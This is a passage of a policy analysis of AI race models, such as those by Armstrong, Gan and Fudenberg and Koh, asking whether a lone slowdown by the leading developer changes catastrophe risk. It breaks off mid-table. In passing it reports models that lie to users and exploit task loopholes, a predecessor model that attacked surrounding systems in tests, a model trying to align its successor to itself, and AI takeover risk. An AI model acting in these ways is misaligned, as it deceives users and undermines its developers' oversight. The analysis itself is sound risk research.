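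Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also make the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is close in capability has a reason to take risks, and two teams are close more often than both are weak. When enmity is low, however, knowing the rival's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

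In this model the stronger team always wins, and each team chooses its safety level once, with no chance to respond to the other's choice. Later models change both assumptions, and their results are more mixed.

### Luck, secrecy and hostile followers

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that the weaker side can win by luck. How often this happens depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning, and as m grows, the side with the higher score wins almost every time. At m = 6, a side wins about 65 percent of the time if its advantage is a tenth of what a side gains by dropping all precautions.

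More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether information is harmful. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, luck matters more, and the states are safer if they know each other's capabilities.

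They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. One example chosen to fit a model is weak evidence for it. But AI developers also keep their best models private for months, so a company could easily rush to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead.

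In the model, each side also takes fewer precautions if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because its own care no longer determines the outcome. When states do not know their own capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides contribute equally to the danger, safety is up to 45 percent lower than when only the winner's conduct matters. A slowdown could have this effect if it leaves several developers at dangerous levels of capability where before there was one.

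Closing the gap can also reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A highly hostile follower that is fairly close behind will use it despite the risk. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer needs to cut corners to have a chance.

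So a hostile race may be most dangerous when the follower is behind but within reach of the leader. A slowdown that brings a distant rival within reach adds danger, and one that lets a close rival draw level may remove some. But a moderate gap can also help prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can work only if the gap is neither very large nor very small.

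### What a lab gains by arriving first

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures speed in months, using the takeoff model and hazard equations from Gan's other papers. Three labs start level, and each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research stays at 5 percent, so a lab can be less careful only by going faster. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Without a catastrophe, every surviving lab keeps a basic value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. The earlier a lab arrives, the better its odds of winning the prize.

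A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes more hazard than:

Nr + k(N − 1)p

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and p is the prize's share of the labs' total value. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k, where k is the reward for arriving early (unrelated to the k in the hazard equation).

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, k at 0.075 and p at one half. A lab that arrives a month later loses 2.75 percent of its expected value, 0.25 percent to discounting and 2.5 percent to worse odds of winning the prize. Because its delay reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard, the month is worthwhile only if it removes about 8.3 percent of that third, three times the percentage lost.

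If the same rule slows all the labs equally, they all arrive later by the same amount. Each lab's odds of arriving first stay the same, and the full reduction in hazard counts as a benefit, so a month's delay only has to reduce the hazard by 0.25 percent to be worthwhile.

| Case | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
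|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and chooses k to produce that result, so the 8.3 percent is not evidence of how hard real labs race. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the 8.3 percent falls to 1.7 percent, which is still about seven times the figure for a common rule.

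Because the labs start level, the model does not directly show how a lead affects them. But its prize formula also works for a leader with two level rivals, if each lab still accounts for a third of the hazard. For the leader to accept a month of delay, that month must then remove 8.2 percent with a two-month lead, 7.0 percent with a one-year lead and 4.6 percent with a two-year lead. Losing a two-month lead would therefore hardly change the leader's willingness to wait, while losing a two-year lead would reduce it much more. If arriving first mattered more than Gan assumes, short leads would matter more too.

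The number of serious competitors has a larger effect. With the prize and k unchanged, a month has to remove 5.0 percent when there are two labs, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. These figures rise to 8.3 and 75 percent with three labs, and to 10.6 and 81 percent with four. This comparison assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every additional lab brings its own hazard, each lab may do less capability research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

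*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches artificial general intelligence.

The effect of an uneven slowdown therefore depends on whether the leader joins a group of rivals or drops out of contention. If it drops out, the others have one fewer competitor.

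### When one of three labs holds back

Gan tests the second possibility by fixing one lab's research share at a low level and letting the other two respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | If all three labs had the same low share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
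| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In this model, when one lab almost stops, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent rather than racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. But a lone slowdown achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule would.

The rivals slow down because each now has a nearly even chance of winning the prize, and a lab that is more likely to win has more to lose in a catastrophe. But speed affects a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half, which is a reason to go faster. The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger.

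Gan finds that when one lab in a level race of N labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the total value, and speed up if it is less. The prize reaches that share when it is N(N − 2) times the basic value each lab keeps. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is one half, the share Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. With four it is two thirds.

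A larger prize also makes every lab race harder in the first place, and a common rule would then achieve much more. This result may therefore not favour lone slowdowns, even in winner-take-all races. The labs in Gan's model also cannot change course later, whereas a real rival could wait to see whether the slowdown lasts.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people playing a simple race game. The players were recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player represented a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. A game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

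The player who had moved furthest won a prize worth £2, on top of small payments each round. Unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in the other two.

Before the experiment, the researchers had registered two main predictions: players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of what players did after the first round:

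| Change in the situation | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| The opponent chose Unsafe in the last round instead of Safe, when the player had chosen Safe | 83% higher |
| The player is one step further behind, after both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| The player is one step further behind, after choosing Unsafe against a Safe opponent | 16% lower |

The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weak. The 34 percent figure is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out how each player began the game. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. When Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed these situations together, players who were behind were not significantly more likely to choose Unsafe.

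The opponent's last move predicts a player's choice better than the size of the lead does. If this carries over to companies, a rival's visible recklessness matters more than a few months of lead, and visible restraint might also spread. The researchers warn that these associations do not prove cause. A player whose opponent often chooses Unsafe may have provoked those choices.

The game also differs from AI development in that a player's Unsafe choices endangered only that player's own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. All the pairs started level under the same race rules, so the experiment did not test whether a race that starts close is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

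### When a level race is slower

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a race between two equally capable and hostile teams is as dangerous as possible. Gan describes a race that is even closer and almost as slow as a common rule could make it. In this race, every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. The labs all work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead, and speed no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also moves every other lab forward, so each takes the whole increase in hazard into account. A month of delay is then worth accepting if it removes more than 0.25 percent, as under a common rule.

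In this model, labs race because they have a chance to pull ahead. Full publication removes that chance, but an uneven slowdown that only brings the labs level does not. In practice, publication would also fall short of the ideal, because a lab that publishes late has a head start until it does, labs could keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use the findings.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two profit-seeking firms may slow down even if they share nothing. In the model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety improves at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what current safety measures can handle, a disaster could occur that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

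The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster the firms would face if both raced from the point where capability and safety are level:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. Permanent pacing is not.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α**, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

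A high shared risk can therefore rule out racing, even though the firms care only about their own profits. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is not too far above the safe level lets its rival catch up, which makes the race safer because both then advance only as fast as safety does.

In the middle range, whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. A leader with a small lead slows down if it expects the follower to join it, and a safe period can then begin. If the follower will race regardless, slowing down until it catches up gives away the lead and earns the leader about 1.5 percent less than racing from the start. The middle range is wider when each firm's progress reduces the other's profits more.

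Secrecy makes pacing harder here, the opposite of its effect in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, so it gains more by cheating. At moderate risk, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. The results differ because teams that choose once can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that keep choosing can also use it to check that the rival is holding back and respond if it isn't.

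High risk does not always produce restraint, however. The pacing equilibrium does not restrain firms whose capability is already far above the safe level, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race between the United States and China in which both sides keep racing because each would lose the same amount in a shared catastrophe, whichever side caused it. The catastrophe therefore does not affect the comparison between winning and losing, which depends only on the prize. This holds if one side's restraint would not make the catastrophe less likely. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can make it less likely, because its own speed determines the risk for as long as it stays ahead.

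### What precautions cost and what rivals can see

A closer race is more dangerous if a small advantage is likely to decide who wins, if the rivals would hate to lose, and if skipping precautions saves enough time to change who is ahead. The time saved depends on the precaution. Scott Alexander estimated that American disclosure and testing laws would delay the leading companies by a few days. A rival that ignored such rules would gain so little that even a lead of several weeks should keep the leader careful. If the precaution is a six-month pause, a rival could overtake nearly any of today's leaders by refusing to pause.

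An uneven slowdown probably does little to make the leading American companies less careful. Their leads are only weeks, so they already face most of the pressure that a close race can create. Their response to a slowdown will depend more on whether they expect it to be mutual. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would help, because a company could then learn within weeks rather than months that a competitor had stopped holding back.

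The danger is greater between the United States and China. The gap is several months, the hostility is stronger, and each side knows less about the other's unreleased models. If the United States slowed down for a long time and China did not, China could go from having little hope of winning to being able to win by taking risks. This would add to the harm the United States suffers from losing months of its lead, but nobody has measured by how much, and the effect would be smaller if China already considers itself close enough to win.

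## The case for judging a slowdown by the global frontier's delay

Even if a slowdown makes the leading developer lose its lead, it can still delay when anyone first builds an AI system that humans cannot control. People who think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe care much more about when it is built than about which company builds it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit and one of the oldest AI safety organisations, takes this position. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task). They want governments to postpone superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment, which could take decades. As evidence,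 they cite easier problems that developers have not solved: users can still trick models into producing forbidden material, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

That evidence comes from 2025 models, and newer ones can behave better. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, though its predecessor often did. But better behaviour today does not settle MIRI's main worry, which is that the hardest alignment problems will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

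Grace is less certain than MIRI that the problem is so hard, but she sees the same flaw in racing. She writes that a victory by safety-minded developers is futile if they have no way to make their system safe enough. Their good intentions hardly matter if they switch on the same machine that a reckless developer would have. Suppose alignment takes ten years of work and the most careful company is six months ahead. If it spends its whole lead on alignment, it adds a twentieth of the work needed.

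*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives another reason to care about the first dangerous system, whoever builds it. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The largest open models fill about a terabyte, so a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Governments can concentrate on the large data centres where developers train models until the first dangerous model exists, but then they also have to watch the small clusters that could run it.

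The AI Futures Project also defines pacing by dates, as controlling when developers build AI above a given capability level, either in the United States or worldwide. The American and worldwide dates can differ. For example, an American law could delay the American date by two years while a Chinese company reached the same level in one year.

### Who can use the extra time

Delaying the global frontier gives everyone more time, while a lead gives time only to one company, whose staff may be the only people able to study its unreleased models. Grace points out that a year's delay adds eight billion person-years, so people would need to use only a tiny part of it well. If one person in a million worked on the problem for that year, that would be 8,000 person-years of work.

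Governments would also have longer to reach an agreement. Grace argues that geopolitics changes often enough for every year to bring some chance of a deal that was previously out of reach. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020, when the coronavirus was spreading. One extra year might therefore lead to an agreement that adds several more.

However, waiting also makes AI harder to control, because dangerous training runs become easier to hide as they need less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 9 to 3,600 over two years. Halting the leader would slow this trend if the leader produces many of the new methods, but would not stop it, so governments would have to use the extra time quickly.

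### How much later the world arrives

Suppose the leader is g months ahead, stops for T months and then resumes. If all developers move at the same speed and copy nothing, the global frontier is delayed by the smaller of T and g months. Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years.

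A leader that keeps a six-month lead and stops later, just before the dangerous level, also delays the world's arrival there by six months. In this simple case, stopping now gains time only if the leader would otherwise never have stopped. A lone halt gains more time than that only if it also slows the follower or prompts others to stop.

A follower that relies on diffusion from the leader can slow a great deal when the leader stops. If it is six months behind and borrows 80 percent of its progress, it catches up in twelve months, by which time it is moving at a fifth of its old speed. If the dangerous capability was six months ahead of the leader, the follower needs another 30 months to reach it. That makes 42 months in total, compared with six for the leader had it continued, so the delay is 36 months, or six times the leader's original lead. This assumes that the leader never resumes and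 that the follower's own research never speeds up.

In Gan's full model, research does speed up. A leader that stops for 36 months at the start of the takeoff period is overtaken after a year but still finishes first, in month 39.6 instead of month 18. His equations also give the dates for other halts:

| Leader stops for | First to finish | Month | Global frontier delay | Leader's takeoff period, not counting the halt |
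|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Leader | 18 | None | 18 months |
| 12 months | Leader | 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | Leader | 30.5 | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | Leader | 39.6 | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Good | Follower | About 48 | About 30 months | Never completed |

A twelve-month halt delays the end of the takeoff period by only about five months, because the leader uses the computing power it has gained to make up the rest.

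The delay also depends on which capability is dangerous. In the 36-month case, the follower passes the leader's stopping point in month 12, so capabilities just above that point arrive only 12 months late. The follower then leads until about month 38. Capabilities a quarter of the way up Gan's scale arrive about 27 months late, and the last ones arrive 21.6 months late.

A late halt delays the end of the takeoff period by more than an early one does. In Gan's model, the leader can halt for nine months at any point without losing first place. Halting at the start delays the end by less than four months, but halting in month 15 delays it by almost eight, because growing computing power then has less time to make up the loss. So if only the date of the most capable systems matters, it is better to halt late, as people who want to save the lead also recommend. An early halt has the advantage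 of postponing weaker capabilities too.

The 36-month result depends heavily on how much research the follower does for itself. Gan uses 13 percent of the leader's research speed, but a tenfold gap in computing power would suggest 32 percent. At 32 percent, under the same equations, the follower would finish between months 34 and 35, before the leader resumes, and the world would gain about 16 months instead of 22.

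When the leader and its nearest rival are both American companies, a slowdown by the leader barely delays the global frontier. Suppose the rival is two months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and borrows nothing. Even if the leader stops for good, the rival finishes only about three weeks later than the leader would have. As far as the date is concerned, Rosenbacke and colleagues are nearly right to warn that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer".

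### Does a lone halt make the race closer?

If the leader stops for as long as its lead, it ends up level with its closest rival, and both may feel more pressure to hurry. If it stops for longer, the new front-runner may have a larger lead than the old one did. Suppose one company is two months ahead of a second and eight months ahead of a third. If the first stops for good, the second soon takes the lead, six months ahead of the third.

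Something similar could happen between countries. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind the United States, and the next developer outside both countries a couple of years behind. If the United States stopped for good, China might therefore lead that next developer by about a year and a half.

This only works if the old leader stays out of the race. In Gan's 36-month case, the leader is behind when it resumes and finishes less than four months later. A rival that expected such a return would have good reason to hurry. To give the rival real slack, the leader would have to stop adding chips or convince the rival that it would not come back. Among American companies, a rival that took the lead would gain less slack, because several companies are close together.

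The rival might also relax because it no longer fears losing. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how each country takes the other's investment in AI as a threat and invests more in response. A visible halt might reverse this, but no country has tried it with AI, so the best historical evidence comes from other fields. Grace notes that countries with very different cultures barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement and these technologies might make them more competitive. China imprisoned one of its own scientists after he edited babies' genes. AI is a harder case because it already earns its developers a lot of money.

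*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a government that is behind would join a pause. Each of two governments chooses to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause, with none. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of C. If both governments think C is very high, both pause ("Safe Harmony"). At lower values, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it ("Subversion").

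A simple case shows how high C may have to be. Suppose that the follower is sure to win if it races and sure to lose if it pauses, and that losing is worth nothing. Racing is then worth:

0.85 − 0.15 × C

The follower pauses only if C is above about 5.7, meaning a catastrophe must be nearly six times as bad as winning is good. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the threshold falls to about 3.7. If the risk from racing is 5 percent instead of 15, the threshold rises from 5.7 to 19. Whether the follower pauses therefore depends heavily on how dangerous its government thinks AI is.

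There is better evidence that rivals would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. DeepSeek, for example, quickly reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning models. Arbel and Tokson argue that OpenAI's release also helped DeepSeek by showing that reasoning methods worked. The American lead had rested mainly on computing power, and the release shifted the contest to algorithms, where Chinese developers could compete. Copying also goes in the other direction. After DeepSeek released its model, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

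But a leader can reduce copying without stopping. Grace recalls that physicists in the 1940s withheld nuclear research so that it would not help Germany. Some sent papers to journals to establish priority and asked the editors to delay publication. An AI company could likewise keep its methods secret and withhold its models while continuing to develop them. A halt is clearly better than secrecy only if the leader's products reveal what works or its security is too weak to keep secrets. Even then, the follower keeps closing the gap during the halt, though more slowly.

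### A costly halt as a warning

A company's warning that AI is dangerous is more credible if the company gives up its lead to make it. Its rivals might reconsider, and governments might impose a limit on everyone. These responses could matter far more than the few weeks or months the halt itself would gain.

A halt by the leading developer could be worthwhile even if it were not certain to lead to a halt by everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the lead raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and that a halt by everyone would lower it by 40. The leader's halt is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a halt by everyone by more than 5 percentage points. If losing the lead adds 10 points of risk instead, the leader's halt has to raise that chance by more than 25 points.

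No leading developer has made such a sacrifice, so nobody has measured its effect. Warnings without a sacrifice have had some success with the public, but the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter did not produce the six-month pause it called for. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work with the institute, report that more than 30,000 people signed the letter and that about 60 percent of respondents in a poll supported the pause. By late 2025, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

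The older precedent of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is more encouraging. Early researchers in the field organised a moratorium on their own work, and then guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Grace cites this as an example of scientists holding back valuable research. But these researchers acted together as a field, which is easier than persuading competitors to follow one company that has stopped.

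OpenAI's partial training pause in 2026 is weak evidence either way. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and the American and Chinese presidents later agreed to set up an alert system for AI incidents, but the break-in probably alarmed people more than the pause did. A longer halt without an accident would be a better test, especially if the company were clearly ahead. A company that was behind would be giving up less, and people might suspect that it wanted its competitors to stop.

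Some people who care most about the global date doubt that one developer can achieve much by holding back alone. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. She replies that regulation and public distaste have often slowed technologies by much more than a year or two. But most of her examples involve many people or institutions holding back, so they are better evidence of what a halt might start than of what one company can do alone.

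### If the new leader is less careful

The halt may put a worse developer in the lead. Whether that harm outweighs the benefit of the delay depends partly on how much of the old leader's safety research the new one can use. Grace models this with two players who divide their effort between safety and capability. In one example, an unaligned system has a 7 percent chance of destroying the world and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The careful player's rival puts everything into capability and has a 5 percent chance of spoiling even a successful outcome. If the careful player also ignores safety, each has an even chance of winning. If the careful player works only on safety, the rival is sure to win but gets half the benefit of that work.

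Grace finds that the careful player should still work only on safety. If risk falls roughly in proportion to the safety research that carries over to the rival, and half of it does, the chance of a bad outcome drops from 14 percent to 7 percent. Letting the rival win for certain, instead of half the time, adds only about 2.5 percentage points, because the rival sometimes spoils successes. By this rough estimate, working only on safety would be worthwhile even if only a fifth of the research carried over.

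The example shows that having a less careful rival is not enough to justify racing, but it does not prove that real developers should stop. Grace says her models are probably not very good, and a hostile rival might ignore the research or be unable to apply it to its own systems. If alignment depends on expensive precautions that only the careful developer would take, the rival would not benefit from them, and the case for keeping the lead becomes stronger.

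### Whether a halt leads to a jump

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that hardware would keep improving during a pause and that capabilities would jump when it ended. At the rate chips had been improving, the same money would buy at least 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from rapid jumps, because researchers would have too little time to notice and correct a fault before the next, stronger system arrived.

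Gan's 36-month case contains such a jump. While the follower is in front, the frontier takes about 26 months to climb the first quarter of the capability scale. Then the old leader overtakes the follower and covers the remaining three quarters in less than two months. The halt delays the most capable systems by almost two years but leaves hardly any time to study the systems that come just before them. The leader could resume more slowly, but it would have less than a year to finish before the follower.

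Moving quickly through the dangerous levels can also reduce risk, because a lab then spends less time operating each system. Gan models a single lab that halts for twelve months at the start of the takeoff period and makes no progress on safety research during the halt. Operating the weak system for an extra year adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but moving faster afterwards removes 0.201. The halt therefore lowers the risk, as would any twelve-month halt that began before month 12.8.

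This result assumes that taking the same steps twice as fast is no more dangerous per step. Belrose argues that it is more dangerous, and if the added danger is large enough, the benefit becomes a loss. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) surveys earlier work and finds that very large jumps in performance are rare when developers increase computing power in small steps, and that general capabilities tend not to leap suddenly. A leader that resumed in small steps could therefore avoid much of the problem, provided it was not rushing to overtake another developer.

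### The loss of influence

A country that stops may also lose its influence over the rules for AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Arbel and Tokson respond that a lead in AI is likely to be temporary, since knowledge spreads quickly and users can switch to another model. They agree that technical superiority has some value, but think the United States could lead by offering safer and more reliable systems.

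A country also has sources of influence besides its best model. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies could stop training and still control much of that supply. But a country that halts before negotiating gives up something it could have traded for its rival's halt. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead even under the agreement they propose. They consider the agreement worth pursuing because they think racing towards superintelligence is even more dangerous.

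### When the date matters more than the lead

The lead matters more if a few months of work on nearly dangerous systems would solve alignment, and the leader would do that work but the follower would not. Halting early would then give up a good chance of solving alignment for a short delay. The date matters more if the leader would not stop in time anyway, or if the work takes so long that the lead makes little difference.

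If alignment takes decades, a few months of delay make little difference. Someone who thinks the work could take anywhere from 0 to 20 years, with equal probability, should expect an extra six months to raise the chance of finishing in time by 2.5 percentage points, whether those months come from a halt now or from a careful leader stopping later. If diffusion stretches the delay to 30 months, the gain is 12.5 points. A lone halt is therefore most attractive to people who think alignment is hard and who also think either that followers depend heavily on the leader or that governments would respond by stopping everyone.

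For a single American company, the case depends almost entirely on that response, because its rivals are so close and have so much computing power. A halt by all American developers could gain much more time, even if China kept going. If the Americans stop for good when Chinese developers are six months behind, Gan's equations give a delay of six months with no borrowing and about 30 months with the amount of borrowing he assumes.

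## Total risk when only the leader slows: one model's results

A slowdown by the leader has two opposing effects on total risk. It gives the leader time to make its own systems safer, but it also lets the follower narrow the gap with systems that may be less safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan accounts for both effects by calculating the probability that either the leader or the follower causes a catastrophe.

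The follower starts six months behind and races at full speed whatever the leader does. It learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and its systems become dangerous once they can automate coding. The leader's takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and would carry a 75 percent risk if there were no follower. Gan stops counting risk when either developer completes the takeoff period, assuming this ends the danger from both.

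| What the leader does | Probability of catastrophe | Leader causes it | Follower causes it | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 months |
| Pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 0 |
| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power and gives safety 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 months |
| Gives safety 25% at its customers' expense, without slowing | 57% | 41% | 16% | 9.9 months |
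| Pauses for 12 months to serve customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 0 |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 months |
| Stays below a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 months |

The two middle columns count a catastrophe only if it comes first, so they add up to the total, apart from rounding. In the model, two of the measures proposed for reducing risk lead to a higher total risk than an unrestricted race.

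### Early delay and late delay

In the full-speed race, the follower adds only five percentage points to the leader's 75 percent risk. This is because most of the danger in Gan's scenario lies at the highest capability levels, which the follower has not reached when the leader finishes.

The safety pause uses up the leader's whole lead, since the follower catches up in month 12. But both have only just automated coding by then, and Gan puts the hazard at that level at about 0.2 percent a month. The leader resumes after a year of concentrated safety research, with four times the computing power it had when it stopped. It regains its lead and finishes about 11 months later. By then its safety knowledge reduces hazard about five times as much as it would have at the end of a full-speed race. The risk from the follower also falls, because it had less to copy during the pause.

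The pause for customers does much worse, partly because it seems to start later. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which covers a single lab, Gan starts this pause in month 10, and the 71 percent figure is consistent with that date. By his equations, a customer pause with the same dates as the safety pause would leave a risk of about 74 percent. So the safety pause lowers risk by 51 points compared with the race, of which about 6 come from the delay and 45 from the safety research. A leader that stops development and only sells access to its models gives up its lead for a small reduction in risk.

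Limiting capability research to 5 percent of computing power stretches the leader's takeoff period to about 33 months. Safety research gets five times its usual share throughout, so the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe in only 11 percent of cases. The follower stays behind but spends longer at dangerous levels before the leader finishes, and it causes most of the remaining risk.

Slowing further raises the total risk. If the leader cuts capability research to 0.85 percent, which is just enough to finish first, its takeoff period lasts 47 months. Its own part of the risk falls to 4 percent, and the follower's rises to 64 percent. If the leader leaves safety research at its usual 5 percent, the best share for capability research is 2.5 percent, and the total risk is 57 percent. If the leader cut capability research to 0.06 percent, the share a common rule would set for labs with no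 foreign rival, it would fall behind this follower after about 14 months.

The risk ceiling does harm by delaying the leader. At full speed, the leader's hazard stays below the ceiling of 4.9 percent a month until about month 13. After that, the ceiling lets the leader advance only as fast as its growing safety knowledge allows, so it finishes about a year later than it would at full speed. It therefore uses up its lead at the levels where a less careful follower is most dangerous. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent. With a follower, the leader causes a catastrophe in 49 percent of cases, and the follower causes one in almost all the others.

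A rule that allows only older models in AI research also slows the leader late in development, because using old models holds it back most when new ones are improving fastest. Gan finds that the rule lowers the leader's risk to 68 percent if there is no follower but raises total risk to 87 percent if there is one. His version requires models to be 21 months old, which he chose because it delays the leader by up to a year. The AI Futures Project's proposed rule would require only nine months, so the 87 percent is not an estimate of that rule's effect.

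### The AI Futures Project's case for slowing late

The AI Futures Project likes the risk ceiling best of the measures. In the worked example that Gan draws on, capping each company's risk lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China. But Gan's own simulation of a ceiling ends at 97 percent.

The group objects to fixed shares of computing power because most of the extra time they provide comes at low capability levels. It cares most about slowing down late, when haste is most dangerous and stronger AI could help with alignment and governing the transition. It also expects a cap on risk to affect more than the speed of development. For example, a company that catches a model trying to align its successor to itself could withdraw the model until it fixed the problem. It could also pay for expensive monitoring of its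 internal AI agents, or give a named person the authority to shut them off.

In Gan's model, the leader carries on as usual until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down and moves the freed computing power to safety. A real company would see the ceiling coming and could start its safety work earlier. The 97 percent figure is therefore fair evidence against reaching a ceiling unprepared, but weaker evidence against ceilings in general.

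The two also disagree about when safety research is most productive. Gan varied his usual assumption, that it achieves as much on a weak model as on a strong one, for a single lab with no follower. He set each measure to delay the lab by up to twelve months. These are the risks that remain, compared with 75 percent at full speed:

| Assumption | Fixed shares of computing power | Safety pause | Risk ceiling | Older models only |
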